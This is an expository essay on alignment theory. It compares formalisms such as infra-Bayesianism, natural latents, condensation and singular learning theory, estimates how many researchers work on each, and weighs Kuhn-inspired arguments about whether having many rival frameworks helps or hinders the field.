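# Whether Many Competing Formalisms Help or Hinder Alignment Theory

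## What are the competing formalisms, and what does it mean to call the field preparadigmatic?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. They train language models in different ways, test how they behave, or look inside them for signs of deception. Alignment theory is the much smaller mathematical and conceptual side of the field. Theorists try to work out what would make a system's goals safe in general, what could go wrong as systems grow more capable, and which guarantees are provable, often for systems that nobody has built yet.

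Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that asks the most basic questions, such as what agents, goals and beliefs are. An agent is anything that acts on its picture of the world to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, or perhaps a company or a program. An engineer who wants to know whether a trained network has a goal, and whether it would keep that goal after rewriting its own code, needs sharper definitions than everyday language provides, and the field has not agreed on any. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began this line of work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey, describes how such research is supposed to lead to safe systems. Theorists would first give a rigorous account of agents that holds whatever the agents are made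 of, then prove what properties aligned systems must have and what they cannot do, and eventually design systems that stay safe while they reflect on and modify themselves.

A formalism is a set of mathematical objects, definitions and proof methods for describing agents, beliefs, concepts or learning. An agenda is a plan of work that usually adopts a formalism. For example, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines alignment between them. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the formalism of infra-Bayesianism as part of this work. Other researchers could use infra-Bayesianism without adopting the agenda, and Kosoy could in principle pursue the agenda with different mathematics.

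The difference matters when counting people, because surveys group work by agenda, and the boundaries between agendas are vague. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), in its version on the web forum LessWrong, treats work as one agenda if it has similar methods or aims, or merely the same leaders and collaborators.

### Six formalisms

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced logical induction in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already sees every logical consequence of what it believes, so it gives no guidance on how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted. Logical induction expresses confidence in such statements as prices, revised day by day, so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

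Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, concerns an agent in a world more complicated than any hypothesis it can hold. A Bayesian agent spreads probability over hypotheses and updates on evidence, and its usual guarantees depend on the truth being among those hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, and their agent picks the action with the best worst case across the set.

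Garrabrant published a second formalism, factored sets, in 2021. He wanted to infer from data what comes before what without first choosing the variables, which standard causal diagrams require. His basic object is a set of possible worlds and a way of splitting it into independent factors, much as the squares of a chessboard can be split by row and by column. He and five co-authors have since developed the idea into "factored space models".

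Two of the formalisms are about concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds that describe the same world in different terms can still translate each other's concepts. Their basic object, the natural latent, is a variable that captures what several parts of a system have in common. Sam Eisenstat's condensation addresses much the same question by sorting the information in data into concepts that different agents would share.

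Singular learning theory came from outside alignment research. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain how models with many redundant parameters can still generalise to new data. Its basic object is the geometry of the parameter settings that fit the data equally well. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others at the research organisation Timaeus now use it to detect when new structures form inside a neural network during training.

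The six formalisms address different questions, and a proof about prices for mathematical statements does not contradict a proof about the geometry of parameters. They clearly do compete for researchers.

### How many people work on each

The 2025 survey covers the year ending 30 November 2025 and gives its estimates in full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one.

| Formalism | Nearest entry in the survey by Arb Research | Full-time equivalents |
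|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | None | No estimate |
| Infra-Bayesianism | The learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Factored sets | Natural abstractions | 1–10, for the whole entry |
| Natural latents | Natural abstractions | Same entry |
| Condensation | Natural abstractions | Same entry |
| Singular learning theory | Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 10–50, for the whole entry |

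Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry lists papers on three of the six formalisms (natural latents, condensation and factored space models). Eisenstat wrote the condensation paper and co-wrote the one on factored space models. The entry also covers work that uses none of the three, so its upper estimate of ten full-time people overstates how many work on them. Taken at face value, the survey's estimates put between four and thirteen full-time people on infra-Bayesianism and these three formalisms combined. Logical induction has no entry of its own, and the general entry for agent foundations, where one might expect to find its users, has no headcount.

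The wider theory section is small too. The table on Shallow Review's website has nine entries under "Theory", and the eight with estimates total 14 to 73 full-time equivalents. That probably overstates the number of people, since Wentworth and Lorell appear under two of those entries. Reverse engineering of neural networks, a single entry elsewhere in the table, has 100 to 200.

A separate count, by organisation instead of by agenda, gives a similar result. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025) lists three active groups in agent foundations: Dovetail with five people, Kosoy's group CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Those eight are a little over one per cent of the roughly 620 people in technical AI safety. The same paper lists MIRI's agent foundations team, which had ten researchers, as closed in 2024, and puts MIRI among the advocacy organisations. MIRI began the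 field but has largely left it, and its team was larger than the three remaining groups combined. Timaeus, with eight people, is listed under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models.

None of these numbers is very reliable beyond its order of magnitude. The survey's compilers acknowledge that they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. A reader whose own work appears in an entry on a different subject found nonexistent papers listed there. The ranges are also wide. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) gave "1-10" for the group that became Dovetail, and its founder, Alex Altair, wrote in to say that the average over the year was about two. The count by organisation is too low, because it omits people who belong to no recognised safety group, such as Wentworth and Lorell. Both counts are also a year old.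 Still, no plausible correction would give any of the first five formalisms a large community, and several of them depend on the continued interest of two or three people.

### Kuhn's account of a field without a paradigm

Members of the field often describe it as preparadigmatic, a word that goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a science in its "pre-paradigm" period has no consensus, and competing schools differ in their procedures, theories, and even assumptions about what the world is made of. Kuhn's own example was the study of light before Newton. Because writers on optics shared no body of belief, each had to lay the foundations again and was fairly free to choose which observations to build on. Kuhn thought these writers were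 scientists and that many made real contributions, but that their work as a whole fell short of a science.

As a result, he argues, the schools make little progress together, and each makes less progress alone because its members spend so much effort arguing with the others about fundamentals.

The rivalry ends when one school solves problems that the others also recognise as important, impressively enough to draw their members away. Kuhn calls such an achievement an exemplar, which is the narrower of his two senses of "paradigm". The broader sense covers everything a scientific community shares, from theories and instruments to values. His exemplars include Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions and Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. An exemplar is useful even if it leaves some problems unsolved, because it raises new puzzles, suggests how to attack them, and sets the standard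 for judging a solution. People who accept the solution tend to accept its methods, vocabulary and background assumptions too, so they stop arguing about those.

In the normal science that follows, researchers take the framework for granted and work on puzzles they have good reason to think they can solve, and the solutions build up. They rarely test the framework itself, and they set aside results that don't fit it for as long as they can. Kuhn thought progress depended on this commitment, even though it sounds like a fault. Researchers lose confidence in the framework only when serious anomalies accumulate, and a revolution may then replace it with another.

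Alignment theory fits the first stage of this story fairly well. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* defines a pre-paradigmatic field as one in which researchers have no generally accepted concepts, theories or methods for making progress, but broadly agree on the cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. That agreement matters because, in Kuhn's account, a breakthrough wins converts by solving problems that the schools share. Turnover has also been quick. Gavin, a compiler of the 2023 edition of the survey, recalled that people had warned him on his arrival that the field was pre-paradigmatic, and that within five years the active agendas had "changed completely". His remark is weaker evidence about the theorists, because he was writing about AI safety as a whole, where the arrival of large language models would have caused upheaval whether or not the field had a paradigm.

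Kuhn's account does not settle whether rivalry between schools is good or bad for a young field. The schools waste effort competing with one another, but the achievement that ends the rivalry comes from one of them. People who want more agreement in alignment theory can therefore cite Kuhn, as can people who want more exploration. His historical examples do not show that a field can mature sooner by choosing a school before any of them has produced such an achievement.

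Another doubt is whether the account applies at all. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that his subject is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Scientists look for theories that explain observations and then check their predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Researchers in agent foundations want to understand real agents, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical, and they are still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones. If he is right, it is unclear what would count as the decisive solved problem. A framework in physics can win by predicting what its rivals could not, but Altair cannot think of an experiment that would bear on his current work.

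In a dialogue with Elizabeth, Alex Altair suggests a possible alternative to prediction. He expects agent foundations to get a paradigm when someone publishes a framework and everyone who reads it recognises the idea they had been trying to find. His examples are Alan Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure and Claude Shannon's definition of information. Neither man was trying to predict a phenomenon, but both definitions were widely accepted and proved very useful.

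Readers of Altair's essay objected strongly. An anonymous critic replied that agents already exist, in the form of humans and current AI models, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about more powerful systems. The critic added that everyone remembers Turing's success but forgets the elegant formalisms that came to nothing. Altair answered that he does intend to make testable predictions about present systems, but after more than three years of work does not yet have a theory definite enough to test. His answer implies that until such a theory exists, the judgement of other researchers is nearly the only basis for choosing a formalism. This problem is not equally severe for all six formalisms. Researchers already try singular learning theory on real neural networks, so its users are much closer to the ordinary position of scientists.

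Having this many formalisms among so few people could bring a working theory of alignment closer or push it further off. It may help because nobody yet knows which mathematical objects are the right ones, and a field that agreed now would probably agree on the wrong ones. It may hinder because results in different formalisms do not combine, no formalism has enough people to finish the work, and researchers can duplicate work without noticing.

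## Are the formalisms rivals, or the same ideas in different notation?

Whether researchers can combine results from two formalisms depends on how the two are related. If they imply different answers for the same case, they contradict each other and at most one is right about it. They may address different questions, so both can be right. One may be a special case of the other, so anything provable in the narrower one is already provable in the wider one. Or they may be equivalent, with every statement in one having a counterpart in the other, so researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

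How much multiple formalisms burden a small field depends on how they are related. Researchers must eventually choose between formalisms that contradict each other, but not between formalisms that answer different questions. Where one formalism is a special case of another, or equivalent to it, the waste is in proving the same theorems twice. A translation theorem, which is a proof that objects or results in one formalism correspond to those in the other, can recover much of that loss.

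### Where the four relations arise

Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguished four levels of pluralism (pursuing several lines of research at once) based on how much the researchers already agree on.

Individual pluralism is variety within the work of one researcher or one tradition. Shimi's example is a team of archaeologists who reconstructed a fifth-century Maya sacrifice from burnt bones, isotopes, colonial texts, oral stories, ruins and images. In approach pluralism, researchers make several attempts at one problem that they all state in the same precise way. In operationalization pluralism, they agree on a problem informally but make it precise in different ways. In problem pluralism, they work on different problems.

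Formalisms such as logical induction and singular learning theory differ at the problem level because they answer different questions. But whether formalisms share a problem depends on how broadly one states it. If the problem is how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, each of the six formalisms addresses part of it.

The other three relations arise at the operationalization level, because we can compare two formalisms' answers only if both make the same informal question precise. Shimi's example at this level is classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Newton's, Lagrange's or Hamilton's terms. For most textbook systems the three versions predict the same motions, so they are equivalent, though each makes some calculations much easier. If they predicted different motions, they would be rivals, and an outsider looking only at the equations could not easily tell whether they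 were rivals or equivalent.

Within a single approach, translation is rarely needed because everyone accepts the same definitions, so results can be combined directly. Some individual researchers use several formalisms, as Garrabrant and Eisenstat do. This doesn't connect the formalisms logically, but people who work in two of them are well placed to notice a connection if one exists.

### A case where two formalisms disagree

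Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on the coin costs 0.45 and pays 1 if it lands heads.

A Bayesian needs a single probability for heads. With a uniform prior, which treats every chance between 0.4 and 0.6 as equally likely, that probability is 0.5. The expected profit is 0.5 − 0.45 = +0.05, so the Bayesian buys the bet. A worst-case reasoner of the infra-Bayesian kind keeps the whole interval and values the bet at the least favourable chance of heads, 0.4. The expected profit is then 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, which is worse than the zero from not betting, so this reasoner declines.

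A different prior would not remove the disagreement. A Bayesian who was sure that the chance of heads was 0.4 would also decline the first bet. But if both reasoners are then offered a second bet, which costs 0.45 and pays 1 on tails, the worst-case reasoner declines that as well, because the least favourable chance of heads is now 0.6. No Bayesian who cares only about expected money would decline both bets, since declining the bet on heads requires a probability of heads no higher than 0.45, and declining the bet on tails requires one of at least 0.55. Yet the worst-case reasoner will pay 0.90 for the two bets together, because the pair pays 1 however the coin lands, for a certain profit of 0.10.

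Which reasoner is right depends on where the interval came from. If somebody drew the coin at random from a bag in which every chance between 0.4 and 0.6 is equally common, the Bayesian earns 0.05 per bet on average and the worst-case reasoner forgoes that gain. If the seller of the bet chose the coin, the Bayesian probably loses. The interval can also arise without an adversary. A frequentist defines a probability as the value on which a frequency settles in the long run, but nobody has an endless run of identical experiments, and a frequency may wander between 0.4 and 0.6 without settling. In that case the long run supports only the interval, and averaging over it would add an unsupported assumption.

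The two formalisms disagree more about how to describe ignorance than about the mathematics. If the set of distributions has only one member, the worst case is the only case and the infra-Bayesian rule becomes the Bayesian one, so Bayesian decision-making is a special case of the infra-Bayesian kind. An infra-Bayesian can also treat each possible chance of heads as a separate hypothesis and put a prior over the hypotheses, which again gives +0.05. The two give opposite advice about this coin when one person models it with a prior and the other with an interval. Saying that two formalisms "conflict" therefore leaves unclear whether their mathematics is incompatible or people are using them to describe ignorance differently.

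### Natural latents

Natural latents and condensation, the two formalisms about concepts, look much more like the same idea in different notation. Both concern latent variables, which are quantities a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as a coin's bias when only the tosses are seen.

John Wentworth's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the odds of any bet about things they can both observe. Their models of what produces those observations may still have quite different internal structures, so the problem is to determine when they can translate each other's concepts. This matters for alignment because Alice could be a human and Bob an AI system. Matching predictions don't guarantee that translation is possible. As the philosopher W. V. Quine famously argued, models can agree on every testable prediction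 and still have entirely different internal structures.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answered with two conditions. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the observed parts and Λ for the latent. The condition they call mediation is that the parts are independent of one another once Λ is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the bias is a mediator, because the rolls have nothing else in common. The condition they call redundancy is that each part on its own reveals Λ exactly, so that there are functions f₁, …, fₙ with

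Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = … = fₙ(Xₙ)

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant, since any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. A natural latent is redundant in this way, and knowing it also makes the parts of the system independent of one another. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk carry no information about another.

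The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. To prove this for two parts, suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Λ determines Λ′.

Translation follows from this. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent is at least a mediator, Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever else it contains. If both are natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names. These are also the only conditions that guarantee a translation whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent is determined by Bob's in both cases only if it is a function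 of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

This applies only if Alice and Bob already agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide the observations into parts. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines with certainty, which is rare in real data. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove approximate versions, which replace exact redundancy with a bound on H(Λ | Xⱼ), the average number of bits still unknown about Λ after seeing Xⱼ. In one of their examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes the median result, and then does it again. Unless the bias is close to one half, the two medians almost always match, so the median is nearly redundant, and the bias nearly determines it.

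### Condensation

Eisenstat's condensation starts from a different worry, that a good summary of the data can be useless for answering questions about it. Abram Demski (2025), in his review *Condensation*, explains condensation with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks have memorised nothing and rely on notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the system is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, with less being better.

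The most efficient library puts shared material in shared notebooks. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so those get their own notebook, tagged with both subjects. A single compressed notebook would store everything in the least space, but the clerk would have to carry all of it for every visitor. Separate notebooks for each question would repeat whatever their answers share, and the clerk would carry that material twice whenever a visitor asked two related questions.

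In the formal version the questions become variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks become latents. There is one latent Y(S) for every non-empty group S of the variables, though many of these may be empty, and S plays the part of the tags. Anyone who has all the latents whose groups include X₁ must be able to reconstruct X₁ exactly, and likewise for the other variables. Eisenstat's conditioned score gives the cost of a question about a group A:

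score(A) = sum of H( Y(S) | Y(T) for every T strictly larger than S and containing it ), over all S that overlap A

The score conditions on larger groups because the clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always fetches the one on differential equations too, so the first needn't repeat what is in the second. A simpler score leaves out the conditioning and adds up the plain entropies. The conditioned score can never fall below H(A), the joint entropy of the variables in A, which is the least information needed to describe them. A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals H(A) for every group A.

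### The same data in both theories

A small example shows the difference between the theories. Let a and b be independent fair bits. X₁ and X₂ each contain a, b and a private bit of noise, while X₃ contains only a and a private bit of noise. The table below compares three ways of organizing this information, with the number of bits each question requires.

| Question about | Least possible | Each variable stored whole | a and b both under all three variables | a under all three, b under X₁ and X₂ |
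|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ or X₂ alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X₃ alone | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| X₃ with X₁ or X₂ | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

In the last two schemes, each noise bit is filed under its own variable. Storing each variable whole is wasteful whenever a question covers two of them, because the bits they share are read twice. Filing b under all three is wasteful only when a question covers X₃ alone, because b is irrelevant to X₃. The last scheme requires reading the fewest possible bits for every question, so it is a perfect condensation. In it, a is the concept that all three variables share, and b is a further concept that X₁ and X₂ share.

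No exact natural latent exists over the three variables. X₁ and X₂ both contain b, so a mediator has to determine b, or they would still be correlated given the mediator. Redundancy would then require b to be recoverable from X₃ alone, but X₃ contains no information about b. Λ = a therefore fails because it does not mediate, and Λ = (a, b) fails because it cannot be recovered from X₃.

That verdict depends on which of Wentworth and Lorell's two 2025 definitions one uses. The proof above uses the one in their September paper. Their March draft defined redundancy more loosely, requiring only that one could remove any single part without losing information about the latent. Under that definition, (a, b) is a natural latent over all three variables, because at least one of X₁ and X₂ always remains to reveal it. Two readers could therefore both cite *Natural Latents* correctly and still disagree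 about whether this example has a natural latent. People who compared the two theories later called the looser version "weak" and the stricter one "strong".

Although no strong natural latent exists over all three variables, a researcher can still apply the strong definition to two variables at a time. The natural latent is (a, b) for X₁ and X₂, and a for X₃ paired with either of the others, so the pairs together reveal the same structure found with condensation. Condensation adds one bookkeeping scheme that covers every group of variables at once, and a single number for how good the scheme is.

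Condensation's finer detail is somewhat loose, because it does not single out b as the concept that X₁ and X₂ share. Let c record whether a and b match. Filing c under X₁ and X₂ in place of b would still give a perfect condensation, since anyone who has a and c can work out b, and c takes one bit, just as b does. Two people who each condense the data perfectly can therefore disagree about that latent on its own, but they must agree on the information it carries together with the latents above it, which here is the pair (a, b).

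### The translation theorems

Eisenstat's paper notes how similar its motivation is to that of natural latents. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang were the first to work out the mathematical connection, proving results in both directions. They did this at a research residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, which support theoretical work on AI safety.

For any group of variables in a condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a weak natural latent over the group, which is approximate if the condensation is. In the example, this gives (a, b) for all three variables, which agrees with the March definition. The result is a strong natural latent when no information is shared by some of the group's variables but missing from others. The bit b is such information, so the strong version fails for X₁, X₂ and X₃ together. No information can be shared by only part of a pair,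 so a perfect condensation always yields a strong natural latent for every two variables.

Conversely, suppose Λ is a strong natural latent over X₁, …, Xₙ. We can file Λ under the full set of variables and each Xⱼ under itself, leaving every other latent empty. Answering a question about a group A then requires H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xⱼ | Λ) bits over the variables in A. By mediation, that sum equals the joint entropy of the group given Λ, so the total is the joint entropy of Λ and the group. By redundancy, the group determines Λ, so the total is H(A), the minimum. In the approximate case, mediation and redundancy each contribute an error, and the error in the condensation can be twice as large.

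The agreement theorems also match. In the perfect case, condensation's theorem is that for any two perfect condensations of the same variables and every group S, the latents at S and above in one determine the latents at S and above in the other. Suppose we turn two natural latents over the same variables into condensations by the recipe above. At the level of all the variables together, nothing lies above the latent, so the theorem reduces to the two natural latents determining each other. Wentworth and Lorell had separately proved this result, that natural latents are unique up to renaming.

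Neither implication holds in reverse. The example with a and b has a perfect condensation but no strong natural latent. For a case with a weak natural latent but no perfect condensation, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let X₃ record whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so a variable that could be computed from each of them alone would have to be constant, which leaves nothing to file under a shared heading. A perfect condensation would then have to treat all three as independent, but any two determine the third. The full data is still a weak natural latent, because removing one variable loses no information, but it is hardly a useful concept.

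A strong natural latent (the September 2025 definition) guarantees a perfect condensation, which in turn guarantees a weak natural latent (the March 2025 definition). Natural latents are therefore a special case of condensation only under the September 2025 definition.

Natural latents have older relatives outside alignment as well, such as the "causal states" of the physicist James Crutchfield.

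### What remains open

In the example where X₃ records whether the other two variables match, the pattern exists only in several variables taken together, and neither theory in its exact form captures such patterns. Many everyday concepts are somewhat like this. Nobody can recognise a dog from one of its atoms, so strong redundancy is too demanding a condition for "dog". Weak redundancy is too lenient, since the dog would still be recognisable after losing many atoms. The right condition presumably lies in between and concerns how much of the dog one needs to see.

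Work on condensation has reached the same point. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, proposes almost perfect condensation, which no longer requires one variable to reveal a latent by itself, only a large enough part of the latent's group. Two such condensations provably match latent for latent whenever the latents differ enough in scope, and match more loosely otherwise. Eisenstat wants to better understand which kinds of data these theorems apply to.

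Eisenstat's own test cases are harder. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's rough position and another the shape of a branch. If seeing the tree requires a sample from every region, the tree latent can depend on the branch, and the two concepts no longer separate cleanly. The same difficulty in matching concepts arises with a random walk, a path that moves up or down by chance at each step. One summary of the walk records its position at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another might divide the intervals at slightly different places and be equally good. The two sets of latents do not match one to one, but each latent in one summary can be determined with fair confidence from a few latents in the other. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best agreement one can hope for and whether it extends to more realistic systems, such as a magnet near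 its critical temperature, where patterns of every size appear at once.

Even his own two definitions were not clearly connected at first. The conditioned score measures how economical a condensation is, while almost perfect condensation is a set of conditions chosen to make the agreement theorem useful. When he proposed those conditions, he could not say clearly how they related to compression. A later proof partly connects the two definitions by showing that a low score implies two of the three conditions, but deriving a low score from the conditions requires a stronger assumption.

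There is a similar open question about natural latents. The March draft allowed a latent to contain randomness of its own, while the September paper requires the observations to determine it. In the post that presented the September paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate latent of the random sort exists, one of the deterministic sort does too, so little had been lost. They then added an update saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the question was still open. Researchers therefore cannot assume that results based on the earlier definition carry over to the later one, even though the two definitions share a name and authors.

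### How long the comparison took

Wentworth was already writing about natural latents in May 2024, Eisenstat's paper on condensation followed in 2025, and Gillen and Chiang's comparison dates from 2026. Both theories therefore existed for less than two years, and possibly only a few months, before anyone worked out how they relate mathematically. Neither ignorance nor difficulty explains the delay. Eisenstat had pointed out the resemblance himself, and Demski's review opened with it. The proofs need little beyond the standard rules for manipulating entropy, and the one that turns a natural latent into a condensation takes a few lines. Gillen and Chiang, who invented neither theory, wrote the proofs as part of a residency.

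One can read this as a success for a field with many formalisms, because two independent attempts at the same question converged and a small amount of work then connected them. But everyone had suspected the connection before anyone had time to work it out. It is hard to estimate how much work the two groups duplicated in the meantime. They certainly proved the uniqueness of natural latents twice, once directly and once within a more general theorem, but the general theorem covers many cases that the direct one does not.

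The comparison also covers only one of the fifteen possible pairs among six formalisms, and probably the easiest one. Both theories start from an ordinary probability distribution over a fixed list of variables, and both are meant to show that two agents will share concepts. Connecting either theory to infra-Bayesianism would be harder. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to what they observe, while an infra-Bayesian agent may have only a set of distributions. Anyone looking for a translation theorem would first have to define what it means for two such agents to agree about the observations.

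## What is the argument that many formalisms are healthy?

People who welcome the variety in alignment theory have mostly given their reasons in forum threads and interviews, a piece at a time. Put together, the reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows which abstractions of agency are the right ones.
2. Every formalism leaves out some detail, so several together locate the target better than one.
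3. Separate bets fail separately, so a field that makes many of them is less likely to end up with nothing.
4. Variety now supplies the parts of a later synthesis.

The conclusion is that the field should keep many formalisms going for the time being.

Much of this argument comes from a 2023 LessWrong dialogue, *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, between Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott, and from its comments. Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, wants agent foundations to be broad in its methods, background knowledge and assumptions but narrow in the questions it asks. Researchers could bring decision theory, biology or economics to the question of what an agent is, as long as they all worked on that question.

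### Premise 1: nobody knows the right abstractions

MacDermott supports the first premise by arguing that most accounts of how advanced AI goes wrong involve agents pursuing goals that people don't want them to pursue, and that existing formalisms of agency don't help much in understanding or avoiding this. He thinks better formalisms are within reach, mainly because so few person-hours have gone into looking for them. He would like many people with different expertise to try, in the hope that a small fraction of them discover something fundamental.

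In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth (2026) is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong description, although he works on agent foundations himself. He points out that statistics, decision theory, economics, game theory and learning theory all study agency and share powerful concepts such as probability. Hardly anyone can master all of them, but he thinks that together they probably contain most of the concepts the field needs. He compares agency to biological life. Living things evolve, carry genetic information in DNA and obey thermodynamic limits, but they work through a great variety of mechanisms. Agency may be similarly intricate, with some common principles but no single underlying theory.

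One commenter replied that the field does have a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, in which an agent picks the action with the best average outcome according to its own probabilities and preferences. The commenter took the anomalies in that paradigm as a sign that a much better one is waiting, as physicists before Einstein might have suspected about space and time. Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but he sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of bounded agents, which have limited time and computing power. One objection was that a theory of bounded agents should surely turn into the theory of ideal ones as the bounds are lifted. Wyeth agreed, but said this only shows what a clean theory would look like if there were one.

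A reply that was harder for him to answer used the example of biologists before Darwin. They knew a great deal about species and organised that knowledge with Linnaeus's classification, so they could have said they weren't confused, without suspecting that they lacked the concept of natural selection. People usually can't tell when they lack a concept.

The disagreement stems from different prior expectations and extends beyond alignment theory. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, place current AI research on a spectrum between the view that intelligence is a single universal capacity and the view that it is many context-dependent capacities with no common measure.

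Both camps can accept having many formalisms, though for different reasons. If a single better theory exists, today's formalisms are candidates for it, and the field will eventually drop most of them. If Wyeth is right, several may be permanent, each suited to a different aspect of agency. Either way, the first premise is fairly safe if it claims only that nobody can name the winner now. It supports accepting the existing formalisms more strongly than it supports inventing new ones. Wyeth would rather that most researchers pick a specific confusion that matters for safety, such as what it would mean to read the knowledge inside a learning system, or what it takes for one system to reliably let another correct it. He makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who he thinks attack the whole subject directly and are very good at it.

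### Premise 2: several partial views beat one

Ammann argues that every scientific approach abstracts away some detail, and that nobody knows in advance which details of something as messy as agency are safe to drop. Different models of an ant colony, for example, each omit something that another one keeps. An economist could model the colony as a market, in which strong scent trails draw workers towards rich food much as high prices draw sellers. A biologist might model it as a single organism keeping itself alive, and a cognitive scientist as a memory spread over thousands of insects.

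Alignment researchers have a special reason to want several models, because the AI systems that worry them most don't exist yet. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, Ammann calls this a problem of epistemic access. Researchers can't test hypotheses on future systems, so they have to study stand-ins, and each choice of stand-in relies on an assumption. Experiments on current models assume that future systems will resemble them. Work on idealised rational agents assumes that powerful systems will come close to that ideal. Ammann's own programme assumes that intelligent behaviour follows similar principles wherever it occurs, so brains, organisms and economies are all informative about AI. Any of these assumptions could be false. She advises being suspicious of every analogy, and more confident in conclusions that several of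 them support.

Triangulating between formalisms only works if somebody compares the results. A tin can casts a round shadow when lit from above and a rectangular one when lit from the side. Someone who has both shadows and knows where each light was can rule out a ball and a box, but only if they know the shadows come from the same object. Ammann, who defends having many formalisms, acknowledges that triangulation requires the different perspectives to interact, and says the field needs places where they can.

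Alignment theorists have done little of this so far. Even the agreement that Gillen and Chiang found between natural latents and condensation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the two theories share a starting point and could agree on something that merely follows from it, whether or not it describes real minds. Agreement between either theory and infra-Bayesianism would be much more convincing. Unfortunately, the most valuable comparisons are also the hardest to make, because the formalisms have so little in common.

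A defender of variety can reply that this is an easily fixed fault in how people work. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations*, an essay on connecting fields, suggests that researchers restate a problem in the languages of two or three fields before trying to solve it. When they find a connection, they should be able to say what is known in each field but not in the other. If they can't, they have probably just rewritten one field in the other's terms and lost something in the process. This advice seems sensible, but following it requires knowing two formalisms well, and very few people do.

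### Premise 3: separate bets fail separately

Gietelink Oldenziel thinks much of scientific progress comes from what he calls pockets of deep expertise, small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years and are mostly opaque to outsiders. These pockets vary enormously in value. His conservative guess is that 90 to 95 per cent of academic work in science and engineering is irrelevant or bad, while a few groups produce most of what matters. So he says funders should think like venture capitalists and make a broad range of highly specific bets.

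Pursuing several formalisms improves the odds of finding a working theory if their chances of success are independent. If six formalisms then each have a 10 per cent chance of leading to a working theory, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent.

Now suppose that all six rely on one shared assumption, for example that a compact mathematical theory of agency exists at all. Say this assumption has a 25 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each formalism succeeds with probability 0.4, and if it is false, none does. Each formalism still has a 10 per cent chance on its own, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls to 0.25 × (1 − 0.6⁶), or about 24 per cent. A seventh formalism of the same kind would add about half a percentage point, and adding more could never raise the total above 25 per cent. A seventh that doesn't need the assumption,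 with the same 10 per cent chance, would add more than seven points.

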